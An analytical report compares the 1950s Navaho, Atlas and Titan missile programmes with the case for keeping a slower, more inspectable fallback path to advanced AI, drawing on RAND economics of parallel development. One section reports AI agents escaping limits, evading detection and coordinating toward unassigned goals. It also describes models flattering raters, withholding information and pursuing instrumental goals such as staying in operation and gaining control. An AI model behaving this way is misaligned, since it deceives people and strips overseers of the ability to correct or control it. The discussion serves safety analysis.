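# Navaho, Atlas and the case for a slower fallback path to advanced AI

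## Two missiles and two ways to build AI

Navaho and Atlas were nuclear missiles that the US Air Force developed at the same time in the 1950s. Both were meant to carry a warhead from the United States to the Soviet Union. Navaho was a cruise missile, with wings and engines like an aircraft, while Atlas was a ballistic missile, which rocket engines launched into space on a long arc. The Air Force cancelled Navaho in July 1957, and Atlas entered service in 1959. People often describe Navaho as the backup in case Atlas failed, though the record of the Air Force's decisions is less clear-cut.

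A similar choice now comes up in artificial intelligence. The leading AI companies are developing ever more capable general systems, using methods that leave even their own engineers unsure why the systems behave as they do. One response is to keep a second effort going that is slower but easier to check, and that could take over if the first goes badly. The rest of this report covers whether that would be real insurance or an expensive delay. The comparison with missiles is this report's own analogy and doesn't come from AI researchers.

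### The four missiles

A cruise missile is in effect a pilotless aircraft. Wings hold it up, and its engine has to run all the way to the target. A ballistic missile has power only at the start. Rockets boost it into space, the engines stop, and it re-enters the atmosphere and falls on a fixed course to its target, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) explains. (ICBM stands for intercontinental ballistic missile.) According to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*, the main engines of Atlas burned for about four and a half minutes of a 43-minute flight. The missile coasted the rest of the way, apart from small corrections by two minor engines.

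Two of the four missiles discussed here were cruise missiles. One was Snark, a jet-powered missile built by Northrop that flew at about 650 miles per hour and had a range of 6,325 miles, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop SM-62 Snark*. The historian Kenneth Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, puts its flight time at 10 to 11 hours for a mission of 5,000 to 6,000 miles. Snark went on alert in March 1960 and was out of service by the summer of 1961.

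Navaho, from North American Aviation, was far more ambitious. A rocket booster would lift it vertically and bring it to about three times the speed of sound, and then ramjets (jet engines that use the missile's speed to compress incoming air) would carry it the rest of the way. Landis's *The Navaho Missile* records that the Air Force wanted a speed above Mach 3 and a range of 5,500 miles. Dividing the range by the speed gives a flight time of roughly two and a half to three hours. The longest test flight lasted 42 minutes, so this time was never measured.

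Convair built Atlas, the first American ICBM to enter service. It reached about 16,000 miles per hour and had a range of 6,400 to 9,000 miles. The 43-minute flight described above covered 6,788 miles.

The fourth missile, Titan I, came from the Glenn L. Martin Company and was also ballistic. It had a range of 6,300 miles, reached about 15,400 miles per hour and took 33 minutes to cover 5,500 miles. The Warren Museum's *Titan I* gives the programme two purposes, to develop a bigger two-stage missile that could also launch spacecraft and to serve as a backup in case Atlas failed. Atlas's official backup was therefore another ballistic missile.

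A cruise missile took several hours to reach its target, compared with half an hour for an ICBM. Werrell points out that the inertial guidance of the time, which tracked a missile's position by measuring its own movements, became less accurate the longer the flight lasted. Fighters and, later, anti-aircraft missiles could also shoot down a cruise missile, whereas there was no defence against an ICBM after launch. The cruise missile's only remaining major advantage was probably its lower cost.

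The slower flight also gave no one more control over the weapon, so it did not necessarily make the weapon safer. A bomber crew could turn back or change targets, but a cruise missile of the 1950s could only follow its programme. When President Kennedy scrapped Snark in 1961, one of his complaints was its "lack of positive control".

### The fast path in late 2026

On the fast path, the leading companies use their current methods to develop ever more capable general AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that answers questions and also uses software tools, deals with people and works through tasks over many steps. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes how companies make such systems in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026. The models first learn to imitate a vast amount of human writing, along with images and video, which gives them more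 encyclopedic knowledge than any single person has. They are then trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust the network step by step to make behaviour they judge good more likely and behaviour they judge bad less likely.

That second stage has three parts. In one, the model learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, on problems whose answers can be checked. In another, it learns to act in the outside world. The third is alignment training, which rewards the model for behavior that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would.

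In several serious incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped the limits set for them, tried to avoid detection and worked together toward goals that nobody had given them. Bengio argues that these incidents resulted from the training just described, not from chance.

People wrote the training text while pursuing goals, so a model that learns to imitate the text also reproduces some of those goals. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earns reward, which only roughly matches what the developers wanted. For example, a model can also win a rater's approval by flattering the rater or withholding information. Most people who have used a chatbot have seen a mild form of this, when it told them what they wanted to hear. After training ends, the model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded.

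Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for nearly any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and a system that is good at finding ways to reach goals may adopt them even though no one asked it to. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding such ways, so on this account the misbehaviour could become more severe as capability grows, unless developers change the principles of the training.

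None of this requires the system to have feelings or intentions. Bengio says explicitly that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for what the training produces, much as we might say a plant seeks sunlight.

Bengio offers the argument as a set of hypotheses, and it seems best to take it that way. It gives a reason to expect trouble as agents become more capable, but it doesn't establish how often they will misbehave or whether better alignment training could keep pace. It does give reason to doubt that the problem will go away by itself as models get smarter. He also thinks the outcome can be avoided through effective governance and a different way of training.

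### Inspectable and controllable

The slower path is AI development that gives up speed or capability so that people can better inspect or control the system. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Being able to inspect a system is different from being able to control it, though discussions of AI safety often mention the two together.

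A system is inspectable if people can find out why it does what it does. It is controllable if the people responsible for it can correct it, limit it or shut it down.

Navaho illustrates both inspection and control. Its first test launch, in November 1956, lasted 26 seconds before the missile broke up. Investigators found that someone had installed a gyroscope backwards, which is an example of inspection. On the next launch, in March 1957, the booster lost thrust and the missile separated too slowly for its ramjets to start. As an example of control, a safety pilot on the ground took over and glided it out over the Atlantic. The second part of Landis's *The Navaho Missile* describes both launches.

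In a real war, an operational cruise missile would have been inspectable but not controllable. Engineers would still have understood every component, but nobody could have called it back.

A large language model that a company runs only on its own servers is close to the reverse case. It is controllable, at least while it stays on those servers, because the company can switch it off, take away its tools or retrain it. But it is only slightly inspectable. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and an engineer who reads them will not find a rule such as "flatter the user" in the way one could find a backwards gyroscope.

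The "slightly" is there because a language model can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. People can read this reasoning, and it is often informative. But the training that produces it rewards the model for reaching right answers, not for accurately describing how it reached them.

Each property covers for some of the other's weaknesses. People have little use for an off switch if they can't tell that something is wrong, or for a perfect diagnosis if they have no way to act on it. Anyone proposing slower AI should therefore specify which of the two it would improve, and by how much, rather than just calling it safer.

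### The question

A fallback programme is a second development effort that people maintain so it can replace the first if the first fails or proves unacceptable. It is a kind of hedge, which means spending resources now to reduce the loss if the preferred course goes wrong. The question is whether maintaining a slower AI programme lowers the chance of a disaster or only uses up time and money.

Suppose a fixed amount of money, computing power and skilled people can be used in one of two ways. In the first case, all of it goes to the fast path, including work on making that path safe. In the second, a share goes to a slower fallback programme. The chance of large-scale, irreversible harm from AI might be lower in the second case. It might also be the same, and then the fallback has only used up resources. It could even be higher, since the people working on the fallback are not working on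 the safety of the systems that everyone is using.

The missile programmes help to show what has to go right for a fallback to work. The Air Force developed Atlas and Titan in parallel for the same purpose. Parallel development protects against a fault in one design only if the other doesn't share it. Atlas had fuel tanks of thin stainless steel that needed gas pressure inside to hold their shape, and according to the National Park Service, some sceptics feared that the whole airframe would buckle when the engines first fired. Titan had a conventional rigid airframe, so the two missiles could not both have failed in that way.

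But both missiles burned their fuel with liquid oxygen, which crews had to keep extremely cold and pump aboard before a launch. The Warren Museum counts this as a severe drawback of both. If liquid oxygen had proved unworkable, the backup would have failed along with the original. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or false assumption defeats both the main system and its backup. For AI, the equivalent might be a mistaken belief about training that the slower programme inherited from the faster one.

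The fallback also has to be ready when people need it, and someone has to decide to use it. That decision is easier if people agree in advance on a switching trigger, which is the evidence or event that would lead them to move effort from the first programme to the fallback.

One way the analogy could mislead is that "slow" means different things for missiles and for AI. Navaho flew more slowly than Atlas but didn't necessarily take longer to develop, whereas a slower AI programme would take longer to reach a given level of capability, or would stop short of it.

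The other difference, which seems to me more serious, is in what counts as failure. If Atlas had failed, the Air Force would have had a rocket that blew up or missed, and a strong reason to want another missile. With the fast path, people worry about a system that works extremely well but does something its makers never wanted. By the time the problem shows, companies and governments may depend on that system, and persuading them to give it up for the fallback would be much harder than persuading the Air Force to replace a missile that didn't work.

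People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think governments or companies should fund a separate fallback programme, because the main, faster path may go wrong in ways that nobody can fix from within it. Others think all the money and effort should go into the main path and its safety, because they expect that a slower programme would fall behind and nobody would switch to it. A third group thinks developers should keep the main path itself inspectable, so that people can check the systems they use.

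## Whether Navaho was really kept as a backup for Atlas

Navaho was a backup for Atlas for two or three years at most, and the Air Force hadn't started it for that purpose. Navaho was the older programme, and until 1954 it was far better funded than Atlas. The Air Force dropped it in July 1957, when Atlas had flown only once and that flight had failed.

The Air Force gave up Navaho five months before the first successful flight of Atlas. People often say instead that Navaho continued as a backup after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and that it ended in 1958 because Atlas had matured. This account gets the order of events wrong. It also makes the decision look more prudent than it was, since keeping a fallback until the main missile works is good insurance.

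### Navaho came first

North American Aviation got its contract in 1946 for a winged missile with a range of 500 miles. The Air Force raised the required range several times, and by 1950 it wanted an intercontinental weapon. Convair had also been working on a ballistic missile, but the Army Air Forces, the Air Force's predecessor, cancelled that project in July 1947. According to Jacob Neufeld's official history (1990), Convair then spent its own money on the problem and lobbied the Air Force to resume funding.

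In January 1951 the Air Force gave Convair a contract to study a long-range missile, which became Atlas. RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, had just reported that better engines and guidance made long-range rockets feasible, and the Korean War had made more money available. But some officers found RAND's conclusions too theoretical, so the contract covered only a study. The first phase lasted six months and cost $500,000. One of its tasks was to work out whether the missile should be ballistic or glide to its target.

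The two programmes had much the same goal. Convair's study called for a range of 5,000 nautical miles, with half the missiles landing within 1,500 feet of the target. Navaho was to fly 5,500 nautical miles with the same accuracy, according to Mark Cleary's *The NAVAHO Program*, part of an official history of launches from Cape Canaveral. But over the fiscal years 1951 to 1954, Snark and Navaho together received about $450 million, about 17 times the $26.2 million that Atlas received.

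Herbert York, the Pentagon's research chief, later explained to the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, why the government had been slow to back long-range missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960) records his reasons. The warheads were too weak and the guidance too inaccurate for the missiles to compete with other weapons. The United States also had bombers, and bases close enough to the Soviet Union to use them.

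In a review that ended in January 1950, the Army and Navy called Snark and Navaho wasteful and costly. Both services were competing with the Air Force for missile work, so their criticism isn't very strong evidence that the projects were bad.

If either programme was a backup in these years, it was Atlas, and $26.2 million over four years didn't buy much of one.

### Atlas moves ahead

In 1953 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson ordered a review of the missile programmes, and a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann studied the long-range ones. By the time the committee reached its conclusions, the United States had exploded a thermonuclear bomb, and weapon designers better understood how to get a very large explosion from a fairly light warhead. This helped Atlas because a lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket and a bigger explosion makes up for poorer accuracy.

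The committee recommended that the government develop a long-range missile. On 14 May 1954 General Thomas White gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority and ordered his staff to speed it up "to the maximum extent that technology would allow", as Neufeld records. The Atlas design shrank from seven engines to five and then to three.

York didn't mention any advice on Navaho when he summarised the committee's work for the Council. In 1953 a second committee, under Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's special assistant for research and development, gave general advice that would have covered it. Gardner's group wanted the services to keep every promising missile project but get rid of unwarranted duplication, which gave arguments to both defenders and critics of Navaho. The Air Force kept the programme going, and from this point it makes sense to ask whether Navaho was there in case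 Atlas failed.

The best evidence that Navaho was kept as a backup for Atlas comes from a National Security Council meeting on 8 September 1955. Donald Quarles, then Secretary of the Air Force, asked the members to see the ICBM as part of a larger programme that included two other important missiles, one of which was Navaho. He admitted that neither had the ICBM's potential, but according to the minutes (National Security Council, 1955) he thought Navaho would be a great help if America came out "second-best to the Soviets in achieving the ICBM".

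Quarles was talking about losing a race, which is not quite the same as Atlas not working. Suppose the Soviet Union had an ICBM in 1958 and Atlas wasn't ready until 1961. Navaho could have filled the gap even if Atlas's only problem was that it was late. A stopgap has to be ready early, whereas a true backup has to work if the main design doesn't. One missile could do both jobs, and after enough delay it would be hard to tell a late Atlas from a failed one. But in that exchange Quarles gave no date or test result that would lead the Air Force to turn from Atlas to Navaho.

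He also used the word "back-up" at the meeting, but for the ICBM. He still considered bombers the main weapon because they were more accurate and carried more destructive force, and he didn't expect a real solution to the ICBM before 1959. So in late 1955 the man in charge of both missiles saw Atlas as the backup to the bomber, and Navaho as useful to have if Atlas came second.

The others at the meeting argued about how much waste to accept. Herbert Hoover Jr., sitting in for the Secretary of State, wanted to try every possible route to an ICBM, including some that would lead nowhere, because he thought a Soviet lead would be devastating for America's alliances. George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, wanted to spend only where the money would produce results. As Wilson later recalled, the Council directed the Pentagon to pursue ballistic missiles at the highest priority and also to explore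 promising alternatives. The discussion had been about alternative ways to build an ICBM, so the instruction to explore alternatives fits Titan better than Navaho.

Five months later, in February 1956, the Defense Department gave Navaho top priority and compressed its tests under the name Project Broomstick. The original plan called for nine controlled flights before North American tried a full mission of flying 1,500 miles and diving at a target. Now the company had to attempt this from the outset, in four flights between October 1956 and May 1957. Landis describes this as a high-risk project that the Air Force knowingly accepted.

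The timing fits a stopgap, since a missile that might have to cover for a late Atlas would need to be ready soon. But Landis doesn't connect the new priority to Quarles's remark, and the Pentagon might have hurried Navaho simply because it wanted the weapon. By late September 1956 the command in charge of development had become slightly more cautious, recommending one successful flight of missile and booster together before the first Broomstick mission. North American didn't manage that until August 1957, a month after the cancellation.

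### The test flights

Listing the launches of both missiles in order makes it easier to see what officials knew when they cancelled Navaho.

| Date | Missile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 1956 | Navaho | Broke up after 26 seconds |
| 22 March 1957 | Navaho | Booster lost thrust; came down 25 nautical miles out |
| 25 April 1957 | Navaho | Rose four feet, fell back and exploded on the pad |
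| 11 June 1957 | Atlas | Engines failed; safety officer destroyed it after 50 seconds |
| 26 June 1957 | Navaho | Came down about 42 miles out without using its ramjets |
| 10–12 July 1957 | | Pentagon and Air Force cancel Navaho |
| 12 August 1957 | Navaho | First flight on ramjets, 9 minutes 26 seconds in all |
| 18 September 1957 | Navaho | Turned off course 16 minutes into the flight and lost its engines |
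| 25 September 1957 | Atlas | Engines failed again; safety officer destroyed it after 63 seconds |
| 4 October 1957 | | Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
| 13 November 1957 | Navaho | Voltage regulator failed after 75 seconds; safety officer destroyed it |
| 17 December 1957 | Atlas | First success |
| 10 January 1958 | Navaho | Flew 42 minutes and 1,075 nautical miles, then crashed |
| 10 January 1958 | Atlas | Second success |
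| 7 February 1958 | Atlas | Tumbled and destroyed itself after 164 seconds |
| 20 February 1958 | Atlas | Same fault, after 126 seconds |
| 25 February 1958 | Navaho | Booster cut out after 15 seconds |

The historians differ on the Navaho flight of 26 June 1957. Cleary writes that the missile performed well until its ramjets failed to work after separation. Landis writes that the booster lost an engine and the missile separated at only 12,000 feet. Either way, no Navaho had flown on its own engines when the Pentagon cancelled the programme.

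The list leaves out launch attempts in which the missile never left the ground. There were ten of these in the first three months of 1957, when the crews were trying to start a series of 1,500-mile guidance tests. The list also leaves out the X-10, a jet-powered test craft that took off and landed on a runway and was by far the most successful part of the programme. North American flew it 15 times in California in 1953 and 1954 and about a dozen times from Cape Canaveral by the end of 1956.

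Navaho's other problems had little to do with its launches. Weldable titanium was scarce, so North American used stainless steel in many places, which significantly reduced the missile's range. The Air Force also relaxed its accuracy requirement by a factor of eight, so that half the missiles had to land within 12,000 feet (about two nautical miles) of the target after flying 5,000 miles. Engineers expected the equivalent figure for Atlas to be about one nautical mile, and the version they tested in 1959 did considerably better.

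### The cancellation

On 3 July 1957 the Defense Department told the National Security Council that the country had spent $11.8 billion on missiles through fiscal year 1957. Keeping every programme going through 1963 would cost about $36.1 billion more, or roughly $6 billion a year (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 329th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1957). Wilson thought the department could afford to spend at most a tenth of its budget on missiles, or $3.8 billion a year. Staying within that limit meant cutting more than a third of the planned spending.

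Quarles, by now Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the Council that the country couldn't support all these programmes. His first example was Navaho, which the department would drop completely "under certain assumptions". The minutes don't include the assumptions or a figure for Navaho alone.

President Eisenhower asked whether the department held a regular "court martial" to decide which missiles to execute. He explained that so many of them seemed to do similar things, and that the country couldn't afford to run them all in search of a perfect one. Such a review is a sensible way to find waste, but a backup will tend to look like a duplicate because it has to do roughly what the main system does.

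A week later, on the morning of 10 July, Eisenhower met Wilson and Quarles to discuss how to respond to cuts Congress had made. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he told them to plan on appropriations of about $36 billion and to hold spending to $38 billion. The memorandum doesn't mention Navaho. But Landis dates the Pentagon's cancellation to the same day and adds that the budget for the new fiscal year had no money for the missile. The Air Force sent its own message on 12 July, which probably explains why histories give various dates between 10 and 13 July.

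It's hard to separate money from the failures as reasons for cutting Navaho. The officials at these meetings talked almost entirely about money, but four Navahos in a row had failed, and a programme with better results would have been a less obvious one to cut. Cleary thinks the prospects of Atlas looked better, and Navaho's worse, from 1956 on. That was a judgment about the future, though, because Atlas had been launched only once when the Pentagon made its decision, and it had exploded.

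In 1957 the Air Force gave up Navaho, its fast winged missile, but kept some alternatives to Atlas. It continued Titan and also Snark, which was slower than Navaho but would have been available if ballistic missiles had proved impractical.

Part of the usual story probably comes from the launches after the cancellation. The Air Force let North American fly five more Navahos, for less than $5 million, to collect data on guidance, ramjets and high temperatures. It then set aside the seven remaining missiles for research supporting the B-70, a planned supersonic bomber, and launched two of them, one in September and one in November 1958, but both failed. The last X-10 flew in January 1959 in a test of anti-aircraft missiles. Navaho hardware was still taking off from Cape Canaveral a year and a half after the cancellation, and someone looking only at the launch lists could easily think the weapon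 was still in development.

Sputnik did loosen the budget for ballistic missiles. The day after the launch, Wilson approved a plan for four squadrons of Atlas and four of Titan. Navaho stayed cancelled, even though both Atlas test flights had failed by then. Atlas was in trouble and the Soviets were ahead, as in the situation Quarles had described two years before, so officials would have had reason to revive Navaho if they had still thought of it as the backup.

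### Titan, the formal backup

After the von Neumann studies, officials decided to provide a backup for every component of Atlas, so that trouble with one engine or guidance system wouldn't stop the whole missile. By early 1955, as York told the Council, these backups had grown into a second complete missile, Titan.

According to Neufeld, Gardner defended parallel development because it insured against failure and because competition between the contractors would save time. The second reason held even if nothing went wrong, which made Titan easier to justify than a backup that would be used only if Atlas failed.

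In September 1956 the Air Force nearly cancelled Titan, as it eventually did Navaho. Quarles had demanded savings, and a senior Air Force council favoured cutting Titan. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the ballistic missile programme, objected that this could delay Atlas, because his people were closely coordinating tests of the two missiles' subsystems. The council gave way and instead cut one of the planned groups of Atlas missiles. When Schriever revised the plan again in November, he saved money on Titan by stretching out its schedule.

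Schriever defended keeping Titan, the backup, on the grounds that Atlas, the main missile, needed it. This was a good argument, but it was no longer about insurance. The closer the two programmes were, the more useful Titan was to Atlas, but the more likely it became that both would share a bad component or a wrong assumption.

Wilson took that worry furthest on 1 August 1957, three weeks after Navaho ended. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), he proposed to keep Atlas at the highest priority and save money on Titan, which he called an "alternative development". He also wanted to merge Thor and Jupiter, two shorter-range missiles. He complained that the country had two versions of an ICBM, one a year behind the other, and was replacing the first before anyone knew it would work. He added that if Atlas did not work, neither would Titan.

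Wilson treated doubt about whether the first missile would work as a reason to spend less, although such doubt is normally the best reason to build a second one. He could do so only because he expected the two to fail together. The minutes don't record any engineering reason for that expectation, and he was looking for savings at the time. He was probably right that some faults, such as a problem with liquid oxygen, would affect both missiles, but probably wrong about others, such as a weakness in Atlas's pressurised tanks. Atlas eventually worked, so nobody found out which kind of fault would have mattered.

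Eisenhower approved the proposal, and the Pentagon lowered Titan's priority. The government had now cancelled Navaho and demoted Titan, the two alternatives to Atlas, within about three weeks in the summer of 1957, before Atlas had flown successfully.

The bet eventually succeeded. The first three test flights of Atlas D, the version that entered service, all failed in the spring of 1959. By May 1960, York told the Council that Atlas had failed only three times in its last 23 firings. He expected Titan to be the better weapon in some respects, such as how quickly crews could launch it, but still considered Atlas more reliable.

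### What Navaho passed on

North American developed the engine of the V-2, Germany's ballistic missile of the Second World War, into a series of much more powerful engines for Navaho's booster. It ran one of them at full power in 1951, the year Atlas began as a paper study. Its engine division, Rocketdyne, later supplied two engines for the booster of each Navaho test missile, with 120,000 pounds of thrust per engine.

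Atlas and Thor both used a modified version of Navaho's booster, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's entry for 12 July 1957. So some of the money spent on Navaho in the early 1950s paid for the hardest part of a ballistic missile, at a time when the Air Force wasn't willing to pay for a whole one.

The other large legacy was the guidance system, which North American called the autonavigator. It was an inertial system that calculated the missile's position with one of the first digital computers to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Engineers had flown it on a training aircraft 64 times by October 1955, before they put it in a missile. Its descendants went into nuclear submarines, Navy attack aircraft, the Minuteman ballistic missile and the bomber-launched Hound Dog cruise missile.

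This success is a bit surprising, given how the autonavigator behaved on Navaho. Landis blames it for the unwanted right turns that ended the flights of August and September 1957. Cleary, however, sees the August flight as a sign that it was working properly until a ramjet blew out. North American had a much improved version ready for the operational missile, but Navaho was cancelled before it could fly on one.

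These leftovers are the best defence of the Air Force's spending on Navaho, but they don't show that it was a good backup. The Air Force could have paid for engines and guidance without paying for a Mach 3 airframe. The shared engines also made the two missiles less independent, since a basic flaw in Rocketdyne's engines could have grounded both.

### Was Navaho the conventional choice?

To illustrate a slower, safer fallback, Navaho would have to be more conventional than Atlas, easier to control, or slower to develop because of the care that went into it, and none of these descriptions fits it very well.

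The general idea of a winged missile was conventional, at least to the Air Force, whose official doctrine in the early 1950s treated guided missiles as simply another type of aircraft. A missile with wings fit this doctrine more easily than one that left the atmosphere. Colonel John Sutherland, who wrote the case for the doctrine, thought push-button war was still many years off. General Earle Partridge, who ran the command that developed new weapons, was furious about the doctrine and predicted that the "old fogies" would go on insisting on the "tried and proven aircraft".

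Navaho's design was far from tried and proven, whereas Snark's was conventional. Navaho had to cruise at about three times the speed of sound for hours, and it needed a new kind of engine, a new kind of computer and some new alloys. Landis blames this "radically futuristic design" for putting the programme years behind schedule and vastly over budget.

Navaho took ten years to get from its first contract to its first launch, while Atlas took about six and a half, and only three from the time it got top priority. But Navaho was slow because its requirements kept changing and its technology was difficult, not because anyone was taking time to understand the system better. When the Pentagon intervened, with Broomstick, it removed the careful early steps from the test plan.

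The case for Navaho is slightly stronger on control. The X-10 could land, so engineers could recover a test vehicle and examine it to find out why something went wrong. Controllers on the ground could also take over a Navaho during a test, as the safety pilot did in March 1957. They took over again on the long flight of January 1958, when the autopilot made its turn for home too wide. One engine went out in the sharp turn that followed, and the missile crashed.

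None of this would have carried over to the weapon, which was to steer by inertial guidance alone. The first design for Titan depended more on the ground because it used radio guidance, and the Air Force did not consider replacing that with an inertial system until 1958.

Navaho was an ambitious design that happened to fly more slowly than a rocket, so the useful comparison with a slower AI programme is in how the Air Force funded, defended and abandoned its alternatives.

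### A margin of safety

Cleary gives the most sympathetic account of why the Air Force paid for both kinds of missile. He argues that nobody in 1953 could have known whether Atlas or Navaho would turn out better, and that planners pursued both "to provide a margin of safety against the failure of either type". He adds that nobody could be sure of Atlas or Titan when the Air Force drew up their requirements.

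"Either type" seems about right for the early 1950s. Atlas was at first a limited backup for Navaho, and after 1954 Navaho was a backup for Atlas. It is less certain that the planners intended this. The Air Force began Navaho years before Atlas existed, and the clearest contemporary statement of that intention is Quarles's single remark about coming second to the Soviets. Cleary's explanation also fits the start of the two programmes much better than the end of Navaho, because Atlas was still uncertain when Navaho ended in July 1957.

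Critics think the Air Force should have spent less on Snark and Navaho and more elsewhere. Cleary grants they have "some justification", and he believes even a successful Navaho would have been replaced by ballistic missiles in the early 1960s. The criticism is strongest for the years up to 1954, when winged missiles got 17 times as much money as Atlas. Eisenhower complained in 1960 that the country had virtually lost the years from 1945 to 1953 in long-range missiles.

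More money for Atlas in those years might not have produced the same missile sooner. Before the thermonuclear tests, the Air Force was planning to put a Nagasaki-type bomb on Atlas, and the design had up to seven engines. According to York, Soviet engineers fixed their design at that stage, while they still expected to need a very large warhead, and ended up with a much bigger rocket than they needed for the weapon. That rocket was available for launching satellites two years before Atlas was.

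## Why a second programme can be worth its cost

While the Air Force was paying for Navaho, Atlas and Titan, economists at RAND were studying how it developed weapons. They concluded that paying for several designs with the same purpose was often sensible, at least in the early stages. Nobody could yet know which design was the right one, they reasoned, and trying a few could cost less than committing to the wrong one.

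Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that the RAND economists were objecting to planners who tried to specify a whole weapon before development began. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) later defined the alternative in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*. A manager using a parallel strategy pursues two or more distinct approaches to a task at once, and success with any one of them is enough. Under a sequential strategy, the manager commits to the approach that looks best and tries another only if it fails.

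### Why early estimates are a poor guide

If planners could predict how each design would turn out, they could pick the best one and save the cost of the others. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) checked how well planners could do this by comparing the earliest and latest available estimates of production cost for 22 military aircraft and missiles.

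The latest cost estimate averaged 2.4 or 3.2 times the earliest, depending on which of two analysts corrected for inflation and changes in the number ordered. The ratio was only 1.2 for cargo and tanker aircraft, which used mostly proven parts, but 4.1 or 6.4 for missiles.

Some projects ended up slightly cheaper than estimated, while others cost six or seven times their estimates. A planner comparing two missiles on paper therefore had little idea which would cost less. A consistent error wouldn't have mattered much for this choice. If every project had cost three times its estimate, the design with the lowest estimate would still have been the cheapest.

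Schedules were also too optimistic. Ten of the systems entered service two years late on average, and the worst was five years late. Performance came closer to the planners' expectations, mainly because contractors faced heavier penalties for missing a performance target than for being late or over budget. The contractors wanted to win work and the military wanted money from Congress, so both had reason to make a project look cheap and quick.

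Even with a perfect cost estimate, the Air Force would not have known how useful a weapon would be. Marshall and Meckling point out that ten years earlier, planners had not foreseen the hydrogen warhead or what it would do for ballistic missiles. The warhead greatly changed the value of air-breathing intercontinental missiles such as Snark and Navaho.

Later experience suggests that the newness of the technology does not explain these errors. A DefenceTalk summary of RAND research reports that growth in the development costs of major American weapons did not differ significantly between decades, in data going back to the 1970s.

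The designs also changed. The RAND economist Burton Klein looked at six fighter aircraft. Four ended up with different engines from the ones planned, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and three ended up in quite different military roles. Only one had roughly the equipment and role its planners had intended. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) contrasts developing a new fighter, which is largely a matter of finding out what will work, with building a bridge, where engineers mostly apply what they already know.

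### Trying several designs and then choosing

Uncertainty is a reason to start several programmes only if the planner can learn about the designs before spending all of the money. Suppose a missile costs $100 million to develop. If nobody learns anything useful until all of that is gone, the planner may as well choose the design that looks best. But if $15 million or $20 million is enough to find out a lot about a design, the planner can start several and drop the ones with bad results. Klein compares this to a detective trying to eliminate suspects quickly.

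Jet engines fit this description fairly well. For $5 million to $15 million, developers could test a preliminary model and predict an engine's performance much better than they could from a design study. Serious problems could still appear after they had spent $150 million, but it was usually clear which engines would be good by the time they had spent a third to a half of the full cost.

Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, turned this into general advice. They thought planners should begin with a course of action that leaves many end products possible, and narrow the choice as development proceeds. They compared two imaginary managers and preferred Mr. Skeptic, who commits money in stages and reviews what he has learned before each one, to Mr. Optimizer, who looks for the best design at the outset. Their advice drew on *Military Research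 and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958), a wider RAND study of postwar weapons that covered many fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing-navigation systems.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), their colleague Richard Nelson concluded that extra designs most clearly pay for themselves when the technical advance is large, when it is very uncertain which design is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

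In a 1961 article he illustrated this with an imaginary fighter plane, an example that *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out in full. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that testing shows the design to be good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months.

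With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million: $10 million for the prototype, plus a 40% chance of paying $50 million and a 60% chance of paying $100 million. A second prototype raises the chance that at least one is good from 40% to 64%. That extra 24-percentage-point chance of saving $50 million is worth $12 million on average, and the second prototype costs only $10 million. So building two is cheaper and faster than building one.

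The table gives the results of several plans. The last column adds $1 million for every month of development, which Nelson assumed was the cost of delay to the Air Force. The figures for three and four prototypes, and the totals in the last column, follow from the same assumptions.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
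| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

If saving a month is worth $1 million, the best plan is to develop three prototypes at once. A fourth saves some time, but not enough to cover its price. RAND's researchers also found, more generally, that the benefit of another design fell off quickly after three or four.

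### When a second design is a waste

Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option in the last row of the table, which is to build prototypes one at a time. The Air Force would build a second only if the first turned out badly, and a third only if the second did too. This plan has the lowest expected cost but takes the longest. On these numbers, it beats building two at once if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. A fallback that runs alongside the main programme therefore has to be justified partly by urgency. Nelson saw this too, and thought that if time wasn't very important, people should do more background research before starting development.

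The result also depends on prototypes being cheap. If each cost $13 million, the second would cost more than the $12 million it saves, so only the time gained could justify it.

The benefit of a second prototype depends even more on the two designs succeeding or failing independently. If they are always good or poor together, the second prototype adds $10 million and saves nothing, bringing the expected cost to $100 million. Real designs will usually fall between these extremes. Scherer warns that trials can be linked in this way when a single organisation runs them all and favors certain broad approaches.

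It is harder to say how quickly developers learn which design is better. Klein had some evidence that they learned steadily. In eight missile programmes, errors in predicted completion dates mostly shrank as development went on. He expected the errors to shrink even faster relative to money spent, because the early stages cost less.

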